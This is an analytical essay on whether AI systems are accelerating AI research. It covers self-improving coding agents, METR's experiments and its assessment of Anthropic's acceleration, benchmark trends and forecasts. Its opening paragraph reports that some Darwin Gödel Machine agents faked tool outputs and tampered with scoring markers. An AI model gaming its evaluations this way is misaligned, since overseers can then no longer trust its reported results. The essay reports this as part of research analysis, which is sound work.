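The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues presented in 2025, is a modern relative of EURISKO. It starts with a coding agent, a language model plus the program that gives it tools and instructions. In each round, an agent from an archive of earlier versions edits its own program, and the system tests the new version on real software bugs. Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score on the benchmark SWE-bench rose from 20 to 50 per cent. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a survey of such systems, reports that some agents cheated by faking the output of their tools and tampering with the markers used for scoring.

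This experiment provides some evidence of recursive gain. When the original agent did all the editing in a comparison run, it made less progress, so the edited agents were apparently better editors. But the researchers did not measure how much work each further improvement took, and the start and end scores do not show whether the gains were shrinking. The language model never changed, and Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that parts of the search process also stayed fixed.

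HarnessX uses records of past tasks to rewrite the program around an AI model. According to *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, this raised scores by 14.5 per cent on average and by up to 44 per cent, with the largest gains for the weakest models. Stronger models had presumably already found ways around the program's flaws. If so, rewriting the program helps less as the models themselves improve.

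AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, can affect the model it runs on. It uses Google's Gemini models to propose changes to programs and keeps the ones that score best. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) lists two of its results: it made an important kernel used in training Gemini 23 per cent faster, and it recovered 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing power through better scheduling. That kernel does only a small part of the work, so Gemini's total training time fell by just 1 per cent. On Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, a gain of that size equals less than a tenth of a point on the Epoch index. AlphaEvolve's developers called the gains moderate and said that the feedback loop for improving the next version took months. They reported one pass through this loop and did not test whether the next Gemini found savings more easily.

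### Faster training for a small model

A small model takes minutes to train, so an agent can try hundreds of changes in a few days. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published autoresearch, in which an agent edits the code that trains a model about the size of GPT-2, runs it for five minutes and keeps any change that helps. In about two days the agent tried about 700 changes and kept about 20. Together, the changes it kept cut the time needed to reach GPT-2's level by 11 per cent, and they also worked on a model twice as deep. Karpathy had missed all of them when he tuned the code himself, but most were adjustments to numerical settings, and he did not consider them novel research.

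The NanoGPT speedrun offers a longer record. Contributors to this public contest compete to train a 124-million-parameter model to a fixed accuracy on eight chips in the shortest time. Between May 2024 and March 2026 they cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes in 77 steps. METR (2026) classified every step and found four that the official history credits to AI systems, each with a human co-contributor. Cunningham and Shetty give the size of two of these, which cut the time by about 1.2 and 0.9 per cent. Muon, a training method that people invented during the contest, cut it by 21 per cent, and developers of much larger models have since adopted it. One AI system did discover that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months.

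METR judged none of the four AI contributions to be deep, but notes that randomly chosen human contributions from the same period look much the same. The history also leaves out failed attempts and the cost of the successful ones. An AI company could run a thousand attempts and publish one, so the history shows what agents can find but not how efficiently.

### Low-hanging apples

Cunningham and Shetty propose a model of why agents might do well at first and then stop. Possible improvements are apples on a tree. Agents pick cheaply but reach only the lower branches, while people can reach the whole tree. If *h* is the share of apples within the agents' reach, the share still unpicked is

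h·e^(−aX − pY) + (1 − h)·e^(−pY)

X is the sum spent on agents and Y is the sum spent on people. Agents find apples at rate *a* and people find them at rate *p*. In the next table, agents can reach 40 per cent of the apples and find those five times as fast as people do.

| Spending | Apples left if people pick alone | Apples left if agents pick alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 82% | 75% |
| 0.44 | 64% | 64% |
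| 1 | 37% | 60% |
| 2 | 14% | 60% |

The agents lead until spending reaches 0.44, but the second unit spent on them adds almost nothing, so running an agent twice is not worth twice as much. On a "very loose" reading of the evidence in early 2026, Cunningham and Shetty thought agents could advance a well-studied problem by the equivalent of a week to a month of professional work before getting stuck.

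The model also predicts that each new AI system brings a one-off jump in progress, rather than the permanently faster rate found in standard models. People then carry on at their old percentage rate until an AI system with a longer reach arrives. The mathematician Terence Tao describes a similar pattern in his field, where AI helped to solve about fifty of the problems left by Paul Erdős and then largely stalled, with some six hundred still open.

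Growth can still sustain itself if each round of discoveries helps the next AI system reach new ones. Suppose ideas are apples on a tree, and picking ten lets the next system reach 20 centimetres higher. The next harvest will be larger if that stretch holds 12 new apples, and smaller if it holds eight. The outcome therefore depends on how many easy ideas lie just beyond the current system's reach, which nobody has measured.

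### The expenditure horizon

In July, METR (2026) defined a measure of the point where the two columns cross. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which the agent and human researchers would achieve the same improvement. METR tested six models on the speedrun. It estimated that a 1 per cent gain takes about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500, based on interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates of the work behind each record.

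The agents started from record 78, which had a training time of about 86 seconds, and each could spend up to $10,000 over five days. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR reran their programs, so their horizons were effectively zero. GPT-5.5 gained about 1 per cent, for a horizon of $2,300, and Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5 per cent, for a horizon of $3,300. The contest's maintainer thought that only about half of GPT-5.5's gain and 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's were worth keeping, and described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs". Progress typically came early and then flattened, as the apple-picking model predicts.

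Human progress did not flatten in the same way. While contributors could still import known techniques, each 1 per cent gain cost only about $200. The cost then rose to around $2,500 and stayed there while the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. In Jones's equation this would put β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, near zero. METR doubts this would hold over a wider range. Its estimates of human effort are also rough, and the horizons depend heavily on them. Opus 4.8's horizon is $120 if a 1 per cent gain costs people $1,000, and $14,400 if it costs them $10,000.

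The comparison between models comes closer to testing recursive gain than any single run. Given the same budget and problem, the newer models found real improvements where the older ones found none, so successive generations became better at improving AI. But human researchers with growing supplies of chips built those generations, and METR's test cannot show how much the older models contributed to the newer ones. It also measures only agents working alone, and people using agents might do better than agents or people alone. The Decoder points out that the test leaves out several stronger models released since, including Opus 5, which Anthropic says wastes less effort on dead ends.

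Newer agents also make most of their progress early. *Infrathon* (2026) had agents try to speed up the software that trains and runs AI models, in 150 runs on 25 tasks. Among runs that made any progress, 93 per cent of those on single modules and 64 per cent of those on whole systems had reached nine-tenths of their final score halfway through their budget, so gains lasted longer where there was more to redesign. On six tasks, *Infrathon* also compared one long run with several short ones that used the same total chip time. GPT-6 Astra did better with the long run on all six, which suggests its later work built on its earlier work. Claude Opus 5.5 did better with the short runs on three.

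### Research with and without a scoreboard

All these tasks come with a number to improve, but researchers often have to decide what to measure. Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on this by giving them the central questions of two unpublished conference papers. Each agent ran on Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results.

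The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents chose sensible hypotheses but tested them on small or artificial datasets. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When automated reviewers found faults, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the study. A repeat of one study with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software failed in nearly all the same ways.

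Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that a machine had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Still, their complaints are about basic research design rather than taste. These complaints suggest that judgment could become the scarce input to research once agents have made engineering easy. Kirgis and colleagues released the materials so that others can check the grades.

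Agents did much better when researchers had already decided what success meant. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in language models, including deception, flattery and inventing facts. For each kind, five agents running on Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tested each one on a small model for about half an hour and shared the results. The leading methods reduced all ten kinds of behaviour, including on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

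Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which people had proposed one, after 6.4 hours on average. However, each person had at most eight hours to write a proposal and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Giving new agents a human idea to start from did not help them. These results apply to problems for which people had already chosen the benchmarks, and making that choice may take much of the judgment the research requires.

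In a further test, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Opus 4.8 with only about 2,400 examples and brought its scores on the ten failures close to those of the released model. One AI system clearly helped to improve another. But the researchers measured the new model's behaviour and not its skill as a researcher, so the experiment didn't test whether the improved model would be better at improving AI systems in turn.

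### Adding more agents

If better agents are slow to arrive, a laboratory can run more of the ones it has. Naam's objection to this strategy depends on how quickly the returns fall. Doubling output takes four times as many agents if output rises with the square root of their number, but 1,024 times as many if it rises with their number to the power of 0.1. In the clearest experiments he found on larger teams, returns looked even worse, with each tenfold increase in agents bringing a fixed or shrinking gain on hard problems. By contrast, he notes, a 2026 model by Alan Chan and colleagues assumes that doubling research labour makes software improve 2.6 times as fast.

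OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations seems to be a counterexample, since around 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours. Naam replies that the number of agents does not show what the additional ones contributed. He is right that the result cannot settle the question without a comparison with a smaller team.

Naam's case is weaker where speed matters. Sunehag cites an analysis by Ord of OpenAI's results on SEC-Bench Pro, a computer-security test. Four agents processed about twice as much text in total as a single agent to reach the same score, and sixteen processed about four times as much. If the agents divide the work equally, four finish twice as fast as one, and sixteen finish four times as fast. That corresponds to a λ of 0.5 in Jones's equation, where λ measures how much extra researchers help. Fully automated research could still accelerate at that value, provided β is below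 0.5. But reaching a known score sooner is easier than making a discovery that one agent would never make, and Naam's argument is mainly about such discoveries.

The best reply to Naam comes from the economist Noah Smith, in his introduction to the essay, which he published on his blog. Smith doubts that the limits of swarms matter much while the underlying models are improving so steadily. Naam's curves hold the quality of each agent fixed, but AI research aims to raise it, and a better model might immediately solve a problem that a thousand copies of the old one could not. The disagreement is then about how hard it is to build better models. Naam expects that to require repeated conceptual breakthroughs, and he sees little sign that parallel agents can produce them.

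### Fixed models, few rounds and easy scores

In most of these experiments the underlying model never changes, which would by itself make the gains run out. Sunehag gives a simple proof for improvements of a fixed size. If finding one takes 100 steps, the search can get shorter at most 99 times, because each reduction saves at least one step. A longer sequence needs larger improvements, and an agent that can change only the program around its model will eventually reach that model's limits. Flattening within a run is therefore weak evidence that gains would level off at a laboratory that trains a new model every few months.

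These examples also cover few generations of systems. The Darwin Gödel Machine's 80 rounds all used one generation of model, and AlphaEvolve's savings and the training of Opus 4.8 are each a single step from one system to another. At least three generations are needed to see whether improvements are getting larger or smaller, because two generations give only one improvement to measure.

Easily scored goals bias the results in the other direction, because they make agents look more capable at research as a whole than they are. In PostTrainBench, in which agents train a language model on their own, the best run averaged 23 per cent of the human baseline, according to *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*. But on the one task with a completely clear score, the agents beat the human experts. The importance of this bias depends on how much of AI research has a clear score. Cunningham and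 Shetty expect agents to contribute less to pretraining than to instructions and tools, which take fewer resources to test.

A direct test would be to train two successors, one with the old model's help and one without, and give both the same research problem and budget. For frontier models, this would mean paying for a second training run just for comparison. Small models would be cheap enough to train twice, but they are poor researchers.

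## What the records of frontier AI progress show

Laboratories have released several generations of models since 2023, with growing help from AI, so the models' test scores cover more steps than any of these experiments. The scores are poor evidence about the feedback loop on its own because they also reflect extra staff and chips, but they are better evidence about whether progress has followed an orderly curve so far.

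### The Epoch index

On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the best score has followed two fairly straight lines, with a bend in 2024. Epoch AI's tables include these models:

| Model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

Epoch AI puts the slope since the bend at 14 or 15 points a year, nearly twice the earlier slope of about 8. Each point represents about 17 per cent more effective computing power, so the earlier slope corresponds to exponential growth of 3.5-fold a year and the later one to roughly tenfold. A forecast made in mid-2024 by extending the earlier line would have been about 14 points too low two years later, or almost a year of progress at the new rate.

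Progress sped up when laboratories introduced reasoning models, which they train to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of progress and checked how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. On three of the measures (the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests), progress had clearly accelerated rather than followed a single straight line from 2023. The best fit used one line for reasoning models and another for all other models, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves also fitted each measure well, so Epoch could not give a precise growth rate.

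If the two-line account is right, a new training method raised the rate of progress once. That is different from a rate that keeps rising, but the two are hard to tell apart with only a few years of scores.

The shape of the curve also depends on the measure, even for roughly the same models. The blogger gleech distrusts most benchmarks but partly trusts three. Improvement is linear on the ECI and exponential on METR's software tasks. On ADeLe, which rates tasks by the abilities they demand, growth was superexponential but has slowed and may now be linear.

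### Time horizons and their limits

METR's time horizon has grown much faster than the ECI because its unit is hours and not points.

| Model | Date | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

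For years METR's chart showed the time horizon doubling about every seven months. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reports that the result for Opus 4.6 alarmed people who followed the chart because the trend was speeding up. *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis, gives a doubling time of three months using data from 2025 alone and four months using data from 2024 and 2025.

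Forecasts depend heavily on the choice of fit. Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon would have to double 7.4 times to reach a working year, which is about 2,000 hours. If the horizon doubles every seven months, models will reach that length in mid-2030. If it doubles every four months, they will reach it in mid-2028, and if every three months, around the end of 2027.

According to the same analysis, time horizons, effective computing power and the revenue of AI companies were all growing about tenfold a year. It treats the match as probably a coincidence, but suggests that horizons may have become more closely tied to computing power. If so, the curve would last only as long as companies could keep expanding their computing power.

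Time horizon estimates for the newest models are unreliable because these models complete most of METR's tasks. To estimate a horizon, METR gives a model tasks of many different lengths, fits a curve to its success rate as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the rate is 50 per cent. When a model fails few of the longer tasks, that length is hard to determine, and a different result on one or two of them can move the estimate by hours. METR therefore warns against relying on values above 16 hours. In March 2026 it also corrected its method, which lowered recent values by up to a fifth. The chart that seemed to show acceleration most clearly is now too imprecise to show whether the acceleration is continuing.

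### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence from inside a laboratory comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's progress had accelerated, and how much of any acceleration came from AI. It worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

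Anthropic showed METR the scores of unreleased models, along with data on training efficiency, computing power, staff numbers, code output and spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

METR measured progress with the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, and found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR repeated the calculation with other statistical methods, other sets of benchmarks and some models left out, and nearly every version gave a figure of about two.

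Three unreleased models contributed to this result. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists them as Models 2, 3 and 4, which finished training between July and October 2026. Mowshowitz notes that an earlier estimate in one of Anthropic's system cards was about 1.7, and that the latest internal models raised it to 1.9. Outsiders who looked only at public releases would therefore see somewhat slower progress at the company.

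METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. This range is wider than the confidence interval because it also allows for doubts about what the scores mean. Most but not all of the team accepted the doubling.

METR was confident that training computing power had not started to grow faster, which rules out the simplest explanation for the acceleration. It thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, but that AI had since become the main cause. Its best guess was that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration in October 2026. Employees said that most of this came from AI assisting people rather than working alone, but METR saw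 signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

METR also looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, training data, and the computing power for training and experiments. It found none that seemed likely to prevent further progress in the next 12 months. However, METR did not have much confidence in this conclusion, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

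METR listed reasons why its estimate of the acceleration might be too low or too high. It might be too low because some growth rates had risen again recently, or because test scores sometimes lag behind real-world effects. It might be too high because the AECI favours tasks with checkable answers, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison.

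### What the redactions leave out

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The full version was about 100 pages long. METR could still publish its main conclusions and state which of them relied on the removed material. But METR acknowledged that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, and that the public would have to trust its judgement far more than is ideal.

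ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a reply from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by an amount that is hard to determine. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would show competitors how to go faster. He acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check and promised a separate report from Anthropic.

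This is a reasonable motive for secrecy, but the secrecy affects the two findings that matter most to whether growth is self-sustaining, the 80 per cent estimate and the absence of bottlenecks. Outsiders can examine the chart of scores but not METR's main reasons for attributing the steeper slope to AI. METR's record gives some reason to trust it. According to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected substantial acceleration. In May, METR (2026) had also criticised Anthropic's February risk report for not adequately supporting its conclusion.

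### Self-reports and lines of code

In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic employees using the company's most capable internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, employees using Claude Mythos 5 had reported about half that.

Such answers are hard to interpret. METR's May review concluded that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence about risk because it had a small sample, coarse questions and problematic framing. METR's previous research had also shown that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. An employee asked to imagine working without AI has to guess how long tasks would have taken, and might not have attempted some of them.

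In February, METR (2026) reported that its latest experiment could not reliably measure how much software developers gain from AI. The study compared work done with and without AI, and a growing number of developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without it. If those developers benefit most, the study will underestimate the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who volunteered, and it could not accurately measure working time when developers ran several agents at once. METR thought developers were probably gaining more than in early 2025, but called its data very weak evidence about how much more.

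Counting code avoids some of these difficulties. According to Anthropic, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company said this "almost certainly" overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, the figure still implies that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's output. Some of his colleagues disagreed.

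A simple formula shows how sensitive the conclusion is to its assumptions. Suppose a researcher's output is proportional to the amount of code raised to some power, with everything else unchanged. Eight times as much code then raises output 2.8-fold if the power is one-half, and 2-fold if it is one-third. If half of the new code is padding, useful code increases only fourfold, and the gains fall to 2-fold and 1.6-fold respectively. All four gains are large, but far below 12-fold.

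### Other explanations for the steeper line

The most direct challenge to METR's attribution is a November 2026 post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that separates the ECI record by laboratory. The 2024 bend came mainly from OpenAI, whose slope roughly doubled when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's stayed the same. Anthropic's slope roughly doubled in late 2025, a change visible in the public scores. Each company therefore sped up once, and the industry's frontier is not advancing four times as fast as it did at first. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's change, since the agents of 2024 were not good enough. Nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's change should not also be the result of large-scale reasoning training, which Anthropic adopted a year later.

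One reply is that AI could be sustaining the acceleration now even if something else started it. METR accepts that other causes were important in late 2025. Rodriguez explains that, in METR's view, a new method, a hiring spree or a new source of data might have started the speed-up but could not explain why it lasted. OpenAI's history weakens that argument because its steeper line also lasted well beyond the change in training. A new method can apparently support faster progress for a long time, unless AI assistance was by then sustaining OpenAI's progress too. The published evidence doesn't rule out nostalgebraist's explanation, and METR's attribution depends largely on what Anthropic removed.

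Adding companies' revenues together can also make growth appear to accelerate when no single company's growth has. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and Anthropic was becoming a larger part of the total. If two companies start with revenues of 9 and 1 and grow 3.5-fold and tenfold a year, their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, even though each company's growth rate stays constant. METR avoided this problem by comparing Anthropic with its own past.

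Ord suggested another reading of the scores, which Rodriguez considers the strongest objection to METR's figure. Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Without the jump, progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. The steeper line rises about 29 points a year, against roughly 15 before October 2025, so a jump of seven or eight points would account for the difference. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fitted well. METR had argued against a jump with no change in slope, but a jump followed by a steeper slope is harder to exclude. There are too few models to choose confidently between 1.4, 1.63 and 1.9.

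The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris answered that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic allowed it to publish. That is a fair defence of METR, but readers cannot see the rest of the evidence. Tadepalli's independent check is more useful. Tadepalli examined public data hoping to cast doubt on METR's result, but came away convinced.

Anthropic's acceleration also looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies'. METR suggests Anthropic may have been catching up, or may previously have tuned its models less closely to the tests. If it was catching up, some of its speed came from adopting methods others had already found, and it would slow down as it ran out of methods to copy, unless AI helped it find new ones.

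Finally, scores on well-specified tasks may not reflect the untidy parts of research, and they could overstate or understate progress. METR notes that AI's progress on mathematics tests has not sped up much, even though AI systems have begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

### What a doubled rate implies about the next step

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if METR is right that AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, AI must be speeding up researchers by far more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but took no part in METR's assessment and did not see the unredacted report.

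Cotra's argument has three steps. First, progress comes from both more computing power and better algorithms. If the two used to contribute equally and only algorithmic progress has sped up, it must have tripled for total progress to double. If algorithms contributed two-thirds, it must have sped up 2.5-fold. She allows a range of 2 to 3. Second, algorithmic research needs experiments as well as labour. If the two are equally important and experiments have not increased, labour must rise by the square of the algorithmic speedup, which is four- to ninefold. Third, faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner, so researchers need ever more help to maintain the new pace. Her very rough estimate for the present gain is tenfold, close to the 12-fold gain that employees report.

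The agreement is encouraging but not strong confirmation, because the estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. If labour accounts for two-thirds of research effort instead of half, a threefold gain in algorithmic progress requires about five times as much labour instead of nine. If a shortage of experiments strictly limits progress, as in the more pessimistic of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates, no amount of labour is enough. A doubling caused by AI would be evidence against that estimate. The evidence would be weaker if Anthropic had also sharply increased its experiments, which METR's published finding doesn't rule out because it excludes only faster growth in training computing power.

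None of this establishes that progress will double in speed again. If it kept doubling, according to Rodriguez, two years of progress would take one year, then six months, then three months, then six weeks. Cotra writes that if the gains compound, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But a single doubling is also consistent with a one-time gain from AI, after which progress continues at a higher but constant rate.

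A one-year average cannot distinguish these cases. The next table shows three paths with the same average rate. Rates are given as multiples of the old rate.

| Path | Rate at the start of the year | Rate at the end | Average | Average in the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step up, then steady | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Steadily rising | 1.0 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| A burst that fades to the old rate | 2.8 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.0 |

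The last column assumes that a rising rate keeps rising at the same pace. Halfway through the first year, the rising and fading paths would each differ from the steady one by about 3.4 points on Anthropic's index, less than half the jump that Ord's reading implies. METR remarked that some growth rates had recently increased again, which favours the rising path, but readers can't tell which rates it meant.

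Even a rising rate would not prove that the loop sustains itself, because Anthropic's staff and supply of chips were growing too.

### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of commitments about handling dangerous capabilities, gives the company a formal reason to measure its acceleration. The policy defines a threshold of "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra describes it, the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause.

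In its August risk report, Anthropic put the speed-up at less than twofold. METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private numbers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to Mowshowitz, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5-fold.

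These figures conflict less than they seem to. The confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 is not meaningful, and "at least 1.5" is compatible with both. The distinction between total acceleration and the part caused by AI matters more. If AI causes 80 per cent of a doubling, AI alone speeds up progress 1.8-fold if the causes add up and about 1.7-fold if they multiply. A company could therefore report that the pace of progress had doubled, mainly because of AI, but that AI alone had not doubled it.

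Anthropic told investors in a filing for its planned stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic said in a later filing that it had crossed the threshold, based on the current pace and what it expected from its next models. The company said it was evaluating the implications.

Anthropic also tracks how much of its research AI carries out. Early in 2026, Claude did almost none of this work from start to finish, but by August it did about a quarter, under human supervision. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Benjamin Todd extends this trend and projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, perhaps with nearly full automation by the end of that year. But the share of tasks Claude does doesn't measure how fast the research moves, since the tasks left to people may be the slow ones.

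### A different picture from OpenAI and Google

Data on everyday work point to slower progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR's time horizons with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their employees use AI. He finds that AI completes much shorter tasks in real research than the benchmarks suggest. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that AI could handle inside OpenAI at an 80 per cent success rate grew far more slowly than extensions of METR's chart predicted.

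Naam blames the way researchers build benchmarks. A benchmark needs tasks that a program can mark right or wrong, and such tasks are tidier than most real work. He credits METR with recognising and working on this problem. He makes little or no use of Anthropic's data because the company has not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's.

Naam's evidence does not directly contradict METR's. METR measured one company's progress, mostly on tidy tasks. Naam's data cover untidy work at two other companies, and the OpenAI trend spans only a few months. AI could double the pace of progress on benchmarks and still struggle with long projects, if people divide the projects into pieces and give AI the pieces it does well. This fits what Anthropic's employees told METR, that most of the gain comes from AI assistance. The faster pace would be harder to sustain if AI had to do the whole job, because nobody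 would be left to divide the work.

### Forecasters who shortened their timelines

METR's report changed several prominent forecasts. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes AI automating its own research and becoming superintelligent by the end of 2027. Some of its authors had since moved to later dates, but they returned to 2027 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). All of them now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive that year unless companies deliberately slowed down. By this they mean an AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AIs. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

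They estimated the date in several ways. Extending the recent growth in AI's research judgement in a straight line gave July or September 2027, depending on how they treated uncertainty. Extending Anthropic's record of automated tasks gave late 2027, and extending employees' reported productivity gains gave mid-2028. They also took their existing model of AI progress and kept only the simulated histories in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026, which gave a median date of February 2027. The median became later when they also required the speed-up to have been 1.2-fold in May, because fitting the full model then no longer required such rapid recent growth.

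The last method has a weakness that the forecasters partly acknowledge. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by that date. Keeping only the simulations that matched the speed-up is sensible if the model was right and an unlikely event occurred. If the model was wrong, those simulations may have matched because of extreme assumptions that also distort their later predictions. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason their model had failed but reached no strong conclusions.

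The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15- to 1.3-fold in 2026. He said the report made superintelligence within one to two years seem much more likely. Shlegeris now put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three. Mowshowitz changed his view only slightly, because he thought the company's public statements had already implied most of this.

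These revisions rely on overlapping evidence. Lifland and colleagues name METR's report as their largest source, and several of their methods use figures from Anthropic. If reasoning training explains most of the steeper line, or if the 80 per cent estimate is badly wrong, many of the revisions lose much of their support at once.

### How earlier forecasts have fared

METR's time-horizon trend provides a simple test of extrapolation. In February 2025 the horizon was about an hour. Doubling every seven months would have brought it to 3.3 hours a year later, but METR measured about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. A doubling time of four months would have predicted eight hours, and three months would have predicted 16. The forecast based on the long record was the least accurate, and those based on the most recent data were closer, as happened with computer hardware after 1945.

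Around the same time, METR ran a pilot study of what people expected from automated AI research, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*. It started from the observation that, if trends held, agents might match human researchers on challenging months-long projects in under a decade. A three-month project is about 500 working hours. Starting from a one-hour horizon in early 2025 and doubling every seven months, agents would reach that length in 2030. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours and doubling every four months, they would reach it around the end of 2027. The study also described economic models in which automation compresses many years of progress into months. METR later estimated a much smaller speedup at Anthropic, with two years of progress compressed into one.

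Forecasts of the speed-up have mostly been too low, if METR's estimate is correct. Greenblatt's range, the *AI 2027* model and the expectations of METR's own team were all below it. These forecasters had little direct evidence about how better models would affect research, and nobody had measured how a rise in a model's score affected that research. Excessive caution about AI does not explain their error, because they take the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously.

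*AI 2027* does better on this measure. Lifland and colleagues calculate that a 1.7-fold AI-driven speed-up in research puts Anthropic five months ahead of the scenario. Naam finds that OpenAI is well behind the scenario on the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. In the scenario, the two rise together, but so far research has sped up without a matching increase in the length of work that AI can do alone.
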